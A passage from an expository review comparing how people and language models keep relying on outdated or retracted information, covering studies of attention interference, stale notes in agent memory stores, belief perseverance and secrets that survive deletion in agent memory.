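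Measurements inside small open models support the idea that the correct value is present in the model but loses to the old one. Guo and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a value from a model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 percent. Old values also received a larger share of the attention in these cases than when the model answered correctly. The researchers then shifted attention towards the current value. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors and made none of the correct answers wrong. The method is not yet a practical remedy because it requires knowing in advance which value is current, but the result is good evidence that attention helped cause the errors.

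Another intervention shows that the competition continues after an update arrives. The researchers altered how attention could find the update in Pythia-160M, a very small model. This corrected 93 percent of errors when the question came right after the update, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, which repeated the old value, came between them.

Mentioning an old value can lead a model to repeat it, even when the mention says that the value no longer applies. Guo and colleagues moved a message of this kind closer to the question in 600 conversations, without changing any wording. The rate at which Qwen2.5-7B gave old values rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. This resembles the worry that a correction makes a false claim more familiar to people, since it usually has to repeat the claim. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave no old values wherever the message appeared.

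The form of the question affects which errors researchers see, as it does in experiments on people. On a test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with open and multiple-choice questions. Old preferences made up 82 percent of its wrong answers to the open questions but 29 percent of its wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions.

Changing a model's attention mechanism might make it ignore old values if instructions cannot. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a small add-on network to reduce the attention paid to outdated entries. A model with this network gave the latest of ten values 97 percent of the time, while every version without it stayed below 18 percent. But the model had only 793,000 parameters, and larger models can track a few updates without the add-on, so the experiment does not show how much the method would help them.

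### Whether models and people differ in direction

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models nearly the same task but asked for either the first or the last value in each category. Asking for the first value measures *retroactive interference*, in which later information disrupts recall of earlier information. With 300 values per category, the models correctly recalled the first value 25 percent of the time on average and the last value only 3 percent of the time. Across all loads combined, every model recalled first values better than last values, and the average difference was large (d = 1.73).

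Chattaraj and Raj describe this as the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning. They acknowledge that the human result depends on the task. It also depends on how long people wait before being tested. In *Interference and Forgetting* (1957), Benton Underwood compared experiments in which people learned a list of words or syllables and were tested a day later. Those who had learned many earlier lists forgot about 75 percent of the new one, while those who had learned none forgot about 25 percent. The contrast between people and models therefore applies at most to immediate tests.

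Missing answers may have exaggerated the difference between first and last values, since the model gave no value in 42.5 percent of the errors on last values. The most extreme case is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On a score that combines accuracy across all loads and has a maximum of about 188, it scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last values. A model would score exactly 22.0 if it were perfect with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. Such an abrupt drop looks more like unusable output than interference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3, so this kind of model doesn't always show a large gap.

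Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because every later token can attend to it, but they did not test this explanation. Researchers disagree about which old values cause errors. Chattaraj and Raj found that with few updates the models tended to return very early values, whereas Guo and colleagues found that they favored recent ones. In Wang and Sun's tests, larger models resisted interference better, but size explained only 6 percent of the variation on last values among Chattaraj and Raj's 39 models. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that proactive interference gets worse under *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory.

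### Whether the limit still binds

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and the best models have since largely overcome the simple form of the problem. Guo and colleagues tested models on 36 scenarios in which one item, such as the identifier of a delivery route, had 256 old values. GPT-4o gave the current value in 4 scenarios and an old one in the other 32, even when it could reason for a sentence first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 34. The task was easier than Wang and Sun's in one way, because the models had to report one value instead of 46.

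Progress has been just as fast on a related test from OpenAI, which hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its reply to one of them. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on conversations of a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on conversations of roughly half a million to a million tokens. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent in the same length range, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

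Strong models still made many mistakes when they had to work out the current value from a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, and asked models what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a list of the final contents instead of the log.

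Of the 22 questions that Opus did not answer correctly, it ran out of space on 9 and named an earlier occupant of the slot on 13. Those 13 wrong answers are weak evidence of interference, because the contents moved so often that nearly every item must have been in every slot at some point, and almost any wrong answer would name an earlier occupant. In one case, Opus traced an item back correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one, which is a slip in a long calculation. The models had no tools, and an agent that could run code could replay such a log exactly.

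The models did much better on a more practical task, in which they booked venues or scheduled sessions after the requirements had changed several times, sometimes because earlier instructions were withdrawn. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, made the best possible choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases they gave no usable answer and showed no sign of having followed an old requirement.

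Even those withdrawals cancelled an instruction and did not declare a factual claim false. The other tests of interference in models use superseded information. A typical retraction involves one false claim and one correction, so the old version does not outnumber the new one. But the retraction may not provide a replacement for the false claim. A model that reliably picks the latest of 256 identifiers has shown that it can find a replacement, but a correction saying that the closet was empty gives no other cause for the fumes.

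### Why search cannot prefer the current note

An agent that saves notes can retrieve the right one only if it has kept them up to date. *Supersede* (2026) found that agents could read an update but often failed to maintain it in a memory of limited size. A larger model or a larger memory did not eliminate the problem, but training on the task nearly doubled the accuracy of a small open model.

Retrieval can also fail to favor newer notes over older ones. Many memory stores convert each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. The question about Peter Sagan's current team names the rider but not the team, so the old and new notes match it about equally well. A note's wording can't show whether it is current, because that depends on whether a newer note exists.

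*StaleBench* measured the problem on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as politicians' offices and football clubs' coaches, and reported results for 468 of them. Similarity search ranked an outdated answer first on 53 percent of questions, and keyword search did so on 59 percent. Sorting the two closest notes by date raised the share of questions with the current version first from 46 to 92.5 percent.

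A good first result does not guarantee a good answer, because the model reads several notes. *StaleBench* compared two ways of managing the store that returned exactly the same first note, nearly always the current one, for all 468 questions. One kept every version of a fact, so outdated notes usually appeared further down the list. The other replaced old versions as new ones arrived. Two models then answered the questions from the top five notes:

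| Model | Dates shown with the notes | Correct, all versions kept | Correct, old versions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the outdated notes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. Showing the dates removed almost all of the loss, which suggests that the models could ignore old notes when they could recognize them as old. Two undated notes that name different teams do not show which team came later, so any reader would have to guess, rely on outside knowledge, or assume something about the order. Qwen may have assumed that the last note was the newest. With the notes in the usual order, sorting them by date lowered its accuracy by 22.9 points compared with plain similarity search, but with the order reversed,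 sorting raised it by 13.9. The error resembles source amnesia more than proactive interference, because the model had the facts but not their dates.

Replacing old notes works only if the software detects that two notes are about the same fact. Matching people and organizations by their exact full names put the current version first for 97 percent of questions. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, that share fell to 17 percent. Matching names more flexibly, both when saving notes and when reading the question, raised it to 83 percent.

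Products can also record that a note is outdated and then fail to use the record. Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks. Ranking valid facts above outdated ones raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 59 to 89 percent. Release 2.0.11 of Mem0 lacked the step that determines whether a new fact should replace an old one. These product tests used only 150 facts and one model to read the results, so they are better evidence of faults in the software than of how the products rank.

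### Labels that never reach the model

Even when software correctly identifies every outdated note, the way it presents the notes can mislead the model. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, wrote 530 questions about invented people, each with about ten saved notes, and gave the software the correct label for every note. One layout listed all the notes without labels. Another removed the outdated notes, except when they were needed to answer a question about the past.

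| Model | Correct, plain list | Correct, outdated notes removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.3% | 81.7% |

Vinayaka concludes that perfect labelling does not guarantee correct answers. This is true of the whole system, but the models reading the plain list never saw the labels. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, keeping all the notes and showing their correct labels raised accuracy by 15.7 points, almost as much as removing the outdated notes did (18.1 points), so the model could evidently make good use of the labels when it saw them. Headings and bullet points made no clear difference in GPT-4o mini or Haiku when every note stayed in the list.

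Software that labels notes automatically will make mistakes, and then both methods can do harm. Vinayaka corrupted the labels until only 55 percent were correct. Removing notes and showing labels each left GPT-4o mini about 12 points less accurate than the plain list. In 28 percent of cases, removal had deleted a note the model needed. Showing the labels kept every note available, but the wrong labels led the model to wrong answers. In a separate test on Haiku, wrongly removing current notes did more damage than wrongly keeping outdated ones. Vinayaka therefore recommends removing notes only after checking the labels on similar data, and otherwise keeping every note and showing no labels.

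Retracted claims would need a label that neither of these studies provides. *StaleBench* explicitly excludes statements that an earlier note was wrong. Vinayaka's labels are "current", "superseded", "expired", "historical" and "conflicting", and none of them means that a note was never true. If an agent filed the warehouse note under "historical", the software would keep it for questions about the past. If an adjuster then asked what the closet had held before the fire, the software would return the retracted claim about paint.

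## When the correction is remembered but the picture is not revised

Better search and clearer labels can help an agent that never saw a correction, but they would do little for a reader who can repeat the correction and still blames the paint. According to the model-updating account, this reader's mistake began when they read the retraction without fully revising their situation model, or picture of the fire. When someone later asks about the fumes, the reader answers from that picture.

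Wilkes and Leatherbarrow proposed the account along with the first experiments on continued influence. A reader who learns that a claim was wrong could delete it from the picture, replace it with another cause, add the contradiction ("the police first thought there was paint"), or rebuild the picture from scratch. All of these take effort. Deleting the claim also leaves the fire without a cause, and people may find this gap uncomfortable.

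Until recently the evidence for this account was indirect. For example, *Why we continue to believe false information* (Willmot, 2019) describes work by Anne Hamby and colleagues, who suggest that people keep believing a retracted claim if it helps them understand what caused what. The retrieval-failure account can explain this too. A claim that explains much of a story is connected to many parts of it, so more questions will bring it to mind.

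### Measuring the situation model

Hey and colleagues aimed to measure the situation model itself, which they believe no experiment of this kind had done. They recruited 435 people aged 18 to 32 to read a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. In the third of eight paragraphs, an informant said that a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped toxic waste. In the sixth, a second person retracted this claim.

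The informant and the retractor were each either a journalist who had reported accurately in the past or a blogger who had spread false information. Half of the participants read a description of each source just before its statement. The others at first saw only the source's name, and read the description after reading the statement and answering questions about it. The combinations of informant, retractor and timing made eight groups.

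The nine questions that followed each statement measured the situation model. They covered matters such as the health risk of drinking the water and the possible legal consequences, and participants could answer them without mentioning the company. Trained raters scored the typed answers from −2 (strong disagreement with the accusation) to +2 (strong agreement). Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including checking sums and reading *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated six statements that fitted the accusation, such as that the company should take responsibility for the incident. These ratings measured continued influence.

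A source's credibility affected the final ratings only when people knew about it before reading the statements. In those groups, the accusation had more influence if a journalist had made it and less if a journalist had retracted it. The informant's credibility explained about 14 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the retractor's about 12 percent. In the groups that learned about credibility afterward, each explained less than 1 percent. These groups had initially accepted the accusation about as readily as people who knew it came from a reliable journalist, so they seem to have trusted an unknown source by default.

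The situation models fitted this pattern. People whose answers showed more of the accusation just after the retraction also tended to agree with it more at the end (a correlation of 0.57).

### How far this counts against retrieval

Everyone in the experiment had read about both sources at least 45 minutes before the final ratings. If credibility worked at the time of answering, by making a trusted statement easier to recall or by prompting people to check where a claim came from, it should have had some effect in the late groups as well. Hey and colleagues found no effect there, and conclude that retrieval alone cannot explain why credibility changes continued influence.

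The delay makes this conclusion less secure. The researchers chose 45 minutes because they expected any loose link between a source and its statement to fade in that time. But people who no longer remember which statement came from the unreliable blogger cannot use that knowledge when they answer, so a retrieval account would also predict no effect. A check near the end confirmed that participants rated journalists as more credible than bloggers, but it showed them the descriptions again, so it did not test what they had remembered. Hey and colleagues consider such forgetting highly unlikely but do not rule it out. The experiment is better evidence that people do not revise a picture when they learn late that its source was poor.

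That failure is also the clearest error in the experiment. Participants in the late groups who had an unreliable informant learned of the unreliability before they reached the retraction, yet they agreed with the accusation as much as people whose informant was reliable. By contrast, people who trust a good journalist's accusation over a poor blogger's denial may be reasoning well. We don't know how much of anyone's agreement was continued influence in the strict sense, because all eight groups read the accusation.

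Some of the results also fit the model-updating account poorly. When people knew the sources' credibility in advance, only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's credibility on the final ratings passed through the revised situation model. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants may have remembered separately that the retractor was reliable. The nine questions may also have measured the situation model too roughly, which would make its role look smaller than it was.

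In the same groups, people's answers from before the retraction predicted their final ratings about as well as their answers from after it. Hey and colleagues infer that these readers had built a new version of the picture and kept the old one. If so, the two accounts partly merge, since both versions could come to mind when readers are questioned. In the late groups, however, the earlier answers predicted neither the later answers nor the final ratings. Ordinary experiments on continued influence seldom describe their sources in such detail, which makes their readers more like the late groups, so it is unclear whether readers of the warehouse story also keep two versions.

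### Evidence from the moment of reading

If continued influence occurs because people fail to work the retraction into their picture of the event, then making it harder to connect the two should increase that influence. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) tested this by having people change rooms. Walking through a doorway tends to make people divide their experience into separate events and makes what they learned in the previous room harder to recall. Someone who reads a claim in one room and its retraction in another should therefore be less likely to connect them.

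In the first experiment, students read about an event such as an emergency landing, either in one room or in two differently furnished ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, their reliance on the retracted claim averaged 4.0 if they had stayed in one room and 3.6 if they had moved, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate group that read no retraction averaged 6.5. In the second experiment, participants played a detective in virtual reality. They read clues that the homeowner's son had committed a burglary, then emails saying he had been out of town. Those who read the emails at the crime scene scored 4.2, and those who first moved to a police station scored 3.4.

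The second experiment found a difference in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted. The move may have made the retraction stand out in memory and so easier to recall, which would favor the retrieval-failure account. But the evidence for a difference is weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if there was one as if there was none. Brain imaging has not settled the question either. Sanderson and colleagues describe one study that found unusual activity while people read retractions, and a follow-up that found it only when they answered questions.

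Readers seem to notice retractions and put effort into processing them. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading short news stories and found signs of extra effort when a passage corrected the cause given earlier. They found tentative evidence that slower reading was associated with less reliance on the retracted cause, but only when the correction did not repeat the original claim. If continued influence came from a limited ability to combine old and new information, people with better working memory should show less of it. Some earlier studies found this, but others did not.

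### Using a claim without believing it

Some people use a retracted claim on purpose, whereas both accounts treat continued influence as a failure, either to recall the retraction or to revise the picture. *To be continued* reports six experiments, with 1,446 participants in total, in which people frequently relied on a claim they recognized as misleading. Those who did so relied on the claim more overall than other participants. When asked why, they said that it was relevant and explained what had happened.

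The usual task may encourage people to repeat retracted information even when they remember the correction. A person who has read that the closet was empty, and is then asked what could have caused the toxic fumes, has few other answers to give. They may tentatively write "paint" because a weak answer seems better than none. An experimenter who counts that answer would record an error of memory or belief that the person never made.

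After the researchers debriefed the participants, reliance on the claim fell most among people who had identified it as misleading. This would make sense if they had been using it by choice and could stop. The drop may also have been larger because many of them had relied on the claim most to begin with. Their stated reasons also deserve some caution, since people can make up a sensible reason for an answer after giving it.

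Other people remember the retraction but don't accept it. O'Rear and Radvansky (2019) found that participants who disbelieved a retraction showed more continued influence than those who believed it. In two experiments, Ecker and Antonio (2021) found that a retraction's effect depended on its source's trustworthiness but not on the source's expertise. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect. Someone who suspects that the warehouse owner has paid off the investigator will go on blaming the paint because that explanation fits their beliefs, and reminding them of the retraction would not help.

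Scoring answers by whether they mention paint groups all these people together. To separate them, researchers have to ask participants whether they remember the retraction, whether they believe it, and whether they meant their answer as a guess. Few of the experiments described so far asked all three questions.

### When models drop too much

A language model with a retraction in its context does not need to remember it, but it still has to work out what follows from it. Park and colleagues tested this with the candidate-selection task mentioned at the start, in which the candidate with the highest score is chosen only if no candidate has priority. The table shows an example of each kind of case. Candidate B has priority at first, and the user then withdraws that priority.

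| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Right answer before | Right answer after | Answer if the model rules B out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B | A (wrong) |
| Answer should change | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A | A (right) |

The last column shows a mistake that would produce the pattern in the results. Once B's priority is withdrawn, B should be treated like the other candidates, but a model might treat it as eliminated. The model would then get every case wrong where the answer should stay the same, and every case right where it should change. When the models wrote out their reasoning, some made this mistake, dropping the candidate that had lost priority and choosing between the other two.

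On average, the ten models did much worse when the answer should stay than when it should change, but they differed greatly. Qwen3-14B scored 17 percent when the answer should stay and 100 percent when it should change, close to what a model would get by always ruling B out. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 91 and 97 percent, so it usually compared all three scores. Gemma-3-4B scored 62 and 56 percent, which suggests it had trouble with the task more generally.

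Park and colleagues adapted three existing reasoning tests in the same way. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to track where they are. FOLIO and ProofWriter test logic. In a ProofWriter-style example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws the fact that Anne is blue, it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models, in percent.

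| Test | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, with a written reason | Should change, with a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Models dropped sound conclusions in both logic tests. When the right answer changed in these tests, it always became "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after any withdrawal would do well when the answer should change and badly when it should stay the same. This pattern did not hold on bAbI, where the models did slightly worse when the answer should change. Writing a brief reason before answering helped most when the answer should stay the same, but the models remained well below their original accuracy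 on candidates, FOLIO and ProofWriter.

Instructions helped much less. The researchers told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep the previous answer if that evidence still supported it. Averaged over the four tests, such instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. On the candidate task they raised it by 8.6 points, but general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 7.0, so most of that gain did not depend on explaining what a withdrawal means.

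Further training worked far better on the task the models were trained on. After training on examples of the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in 99.8 percent of cases, up from 17.1 percent, and still changed it whenever it should. Across the five models, training on each of the other tests improved accuracy on that test by 32 to 53 points where the answer should stay. But models trained only on the candidate task gained 2 to 6 points on average on the other tests, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 11 points on FOLIO. The models apparently learned to handle withdrawals in one kind of problem but learned little about withdrawals in general. By contrast, Doyle's truth maintenance system checks any recorded conclusion the same way, by looking for reasons that still hold.

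### The opposite of the human error

These models err in the opposite direction from people, so a remedy that makes people more suspicious of an old conclusion could make the models worse by pushing them to abandon answers that are still right.

The contrast is less certain than it looks, because the tasks differ. The rules of the candidate task specify exactly what to do once the priority has gone, while nothing in the warehouse story replaces the paint. Experiments on people also seldom include conclusions that should survive the correction, so they could easily miss people who discard too much. The low direct estimates that Madsen and colleagues collected hint at this. The ten models were also small by current standards and came from older families, so the size of their error is weak evidence about the best models now in use.

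Models can be much less likely to correct an error when nobody prompts them to reconsider. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that a model had the knowledge to reject. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They let three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters continue writing after such answers. The best model retracted 26 percent of its errors on one set of questions, and the worst retracted 1.5 percent on another.

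Yang and Jia used a probe to look for a signal of whether the model was treating its answer as correct. The signal was a poor predictor of whether the answer was correct, but it reliably predicted whether the model would retract it. Pushing the signal towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of their answers, both right and wrong, and pushing it towards "correct" almost completely stopped the retractions. In these cases the model had access to the contradicting fact, but the fact had not affected how the model treated its answer. The researchers excluded reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to correct a mistake.

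### Finding the update and not acting on it

Chao and colleagues tested whether language models that know about a change also act on it. Their benchmark of outdated information, *STALE*, contains 400 everyday scenarios hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

Each scenario comes with three questions, which the researchers put to the model separately so that one could not give away the answer to another. In the case of the cyclist with the broken leg, they might be:

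- **Direct question:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary request:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows the percentage of responses that took the change into account. The last two rows are for memory systems built around GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

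| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B often identified a change when asked about it but didn't account for it when planning. GPT-5.4 usually missed the change even when asked directly, so its low score comes mainly from failing to recognize the change. Every model did badly when the question was worded as if the old situation still held. These scores date from May 2026, and later models may do much better.

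Changes that affected an old statement indirectly were harder to handle than changes to the stated fact itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92 percent of direct questions correctly when the fact itself changed, such as when the user moved to another city, but 69 percent when the effect was indirect, such as a broken leg affecting the user's cycling. Some of these cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. A maintenance plan can also be useful to someone with a broken leg, so a low score on requests with false premises partly reflects the model's tendency to do what the user asks.

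The records of LightMem, a memory system built by other researchers, show where an update can fail. When a new statement arrived, the note it made outdated was among the three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases. The software classified only 3.3 percent of these old notes as needing changes, so the old and new versions stayed in the store together. When answering, LightMem usually retrieved the new information. Even then, its answers failed to reflect it for 56 percent of direct questions, 79 percent of ordinary requests and 99 percent of false premises.

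This resembles the failure that the model-updating account describes, since the system received the new information but did not revise what it already held. Chao and colleagues looked for something similar inside two Qwen models that had the whole history in their context. The models attended little to the old conversation while processing the new one. They attended much more to both conversations once the question arrived, and they tended to answer ordinary requests correctly when more of that attention went to the new conversation. These models therefore seem to resolve the conflict when they answer, whereas people resolve at least some of it as they read. A model of this kind cannot go back and change what it computed for the old conversation, because each part of the text affects only what comes after it.

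CUPMem, a system built by Chao and colleagues, revises stored notes when new information arrives. It looks for older notes that the information might affect, including notes on other subjects, and uses a language model to determine whether each should be kept, replaced, or marked as outdated or unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from questions with a false premise. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored 37.5 percent, while Gemini scored 63 percent without any memory system, so an accurate record of what had changed did not ensure a suitable plan.

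A model can do worse with outdated notes than with none. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross a 64-square grid of safe ice and deadly holes. The model's memory held one note about each square, but about 14 percent of the notes were wrong because those squares had since changed. At every step, the model also received a correct description of the whole grid. GPT-4o died in 28.0 percent of attempts without the notes and in 74.4 percent with them.

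GPT-4o was good at picking out the wrong notes in a text description when that was its only task. When it did this first and the notes it flagged were removed, deaths fell to 31.6 percent. Using labels that were always correct to decide which notes to remove gave no significant further improvement. The remaining deaths came mostly from how the model chose its moves.

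## When conclusions and copies outlive the claim they came from

People can accept that a piece of evidence was false and still keep the conclusion they drew from it. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The experimenters then told the students that the scores had been assigned at random before the test. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the test and overheard the explanation kept the same false impressions of the student's ability. The students' false beliefs about themselves generally disappeared when the experimenters also described how such impressions persist.

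Someone told that they are insightful may want to keep believing it, so Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a subject in which students had no personal stake and gave them very little evidence. Each student read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered a test that offered risky and cautious options. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter took risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Most of the students later learned that the evidence was invented and that others had received the opposite version. They then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

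The table gives the predicted figure for good firefighters minus the figure for bad ones, in percentage points. If students had completely discarded the invented evidence, the two groups would have made the same predictions and the gap would have been about zero.

| Experiment | What the students did | Saw risk-taking succeed | Saw caution succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wrote an explanation; never told | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
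| First | Wrote an explanation; then told | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Second | No explanation; never told | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Second | No explanation; told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Second | Wrote an explanation; then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

In the second experiment, 45 percent of the gap remained among students who had not explained the pattern, and 84 percent among those who had. The 84 percent figure may be too high. No group wrote an explanation without then learning the truth, so writing one may have strengthened the belief before the students learned the truth. Each group had only ten students.

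The students came up with explanations easily. Some described a firefighter who braves the flames to save a family, and others one who weighs the danger before acting. Such stories support the conclusion without relying on the two invented files, so they still seem convincing after the files are discredited. One student who had seen risk-taking succeed told the experimenters that nobody could ever believe the opposite.

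The students learned that the files were invented, but nobody told them that risk-taking and success were unrelated. A student's conclusion could therefore still have been true, and Anderson and colleagues accept that an individual might reasonably keep it after noticing a real cause for the relationship. But the files had led the two groups to opposite conclusions, so at least one group was wrong.

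### Conclusions that a correction does not mention

People also draw conclusions from news stories that go beyond what the stories report. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 American adults read an article about an invented fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it weakened people's inferences about the personality and likely behavior of the article's subject. The result was the same in a second experiment, which tested several correction formats with 429 Dutch adults.

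Their explanation is that a correction often has no logical bearing on the inference. Learning that the fraud never happened removes the reason to think the accused is dishonest without establishing that they are honest, and readers have to notice for themselves that the reason is gone. The wording of the questions may also contribute, because people can answer a question about the fraud by repeating the correction, but they can't answer a question about honesty that way.

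Mickelberg and colleagues' three experiments on John loosely fit this pattern. In two of them, the retraction removed a smaller share of the damage to his likability than of the effect on answers to the inference questions.

*As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reports that corrections reduced belief in a claim more than they repaired the negative attitudes it had caused. Unfavorable false claims related to COVID-19 kept influencing people after correction. When a false claim was favorable, correcting it left people with a lower opinion of its subject than they had held before reading anything. A test that measures only belief in the claim would miss both results.

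False claims that a story only implies seem to be even harder to correct than those it states. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes a series of experiments by Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza. In the first, 357 students read a report of a jewelry theft. Readers who work out the culprit for themselves may build an explanation in the process, as the students did with the firefighters.

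### Copies in an agent's memory

An agent saves its conclusions as separate pieces of text, so correcting the message they came from does not change them.

Ameur and colleagues traced this process by planting 35 invented secrets in long conversations. The agent saved one as the fact "Caroline's new apartment door code is 28352", together with the building manager's name. Before writing memories about each new session, it fetched the three most similar earlier memories, so a detail from one message could keep passing into new memories.

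In the run that produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns, each derived memory traced back to an average of 167 original turns, directly or through earlier summaries. Each turn had an average of 58 derived memories that traced back to it. Most of those memories did not repeat what the turn said, but the model had the turn, or something written from it, in its context when it wrote them. The exact secret appeared in a derived memory in 14 of the 35 cases, and its general subject appeared in 22.

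A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, copied more, putting 60 of 71 secrets into derived memories word for word. The researchers then made the original messages permanently unreadable but left the derived memories alone. Someone with access to the store could still recover 67 of the 71 secrets in some form.

Agents that keep one running note and rewrite it at every step have a related problem. They base each version partly on the last, so an error can persist without any other record to support it. In the episode described in *KEEPER*, the false claim about a substance in the metal pot survived repeated observations that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the agent never recorded in the note that it had been wrong. The researchers picked this episode after looking at the results, and the model was small, so the episode shows that such errors happen but not how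 often.

### Working out a deleted fact again

A store with no copies of a fact may still contain enough to work it out. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) places 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations averaging 2,893 turns. In one, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages mention the contract with the firm, the owner's name, her marriage and her husband's job, which together reveal the secret even though no single message does.

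The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything the agent had written from it. They then gave a model all the remaining relevant entries and a multiple-choice question. Across five memory designs and four models, it recovered 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. When the model had to rely on the agent's own search, it recovered 17 to 77 percent. An assistant that can no longer answer a question may therefore still have the answer in its store, and a different question could retrieve it.

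Two of the five designs saved only the original messages, and 96 to 99 percent of the secrets were still recoverable from them, so summaries were not the main cause.

Deleting ten messages still left 39 to 76 percent of the secrets recoverable, although deleting the right three would have been enough on average, and no secret needed more than five. The software searched for 20 messages related to the user's request, and a language model chose ten of them to delete, but the search found only about half of the relevant messages. It could miss a message about a dinner, for example, which shares a name with the request to forget the contract but little of its wording. When the software searched for 60 messages and still deleted ten, recovery fell by a further 12 to 24 percentage points in the systems tested.

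Because Zhang and colleagues built every conversation so that the secret would follow from other messages, these figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also do not measure continued influence, since the secrets are true within the story and a model that works one out has reasoned correctly. This is a failure for a user who wants privacy, but an agent revising its beliefs can have good reason to keep a conclusion that other evidence still supports. If the remaining evidence supports a retracted claim, either that evidence is also wrong or the retraction should be rechecked.

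### Following the links

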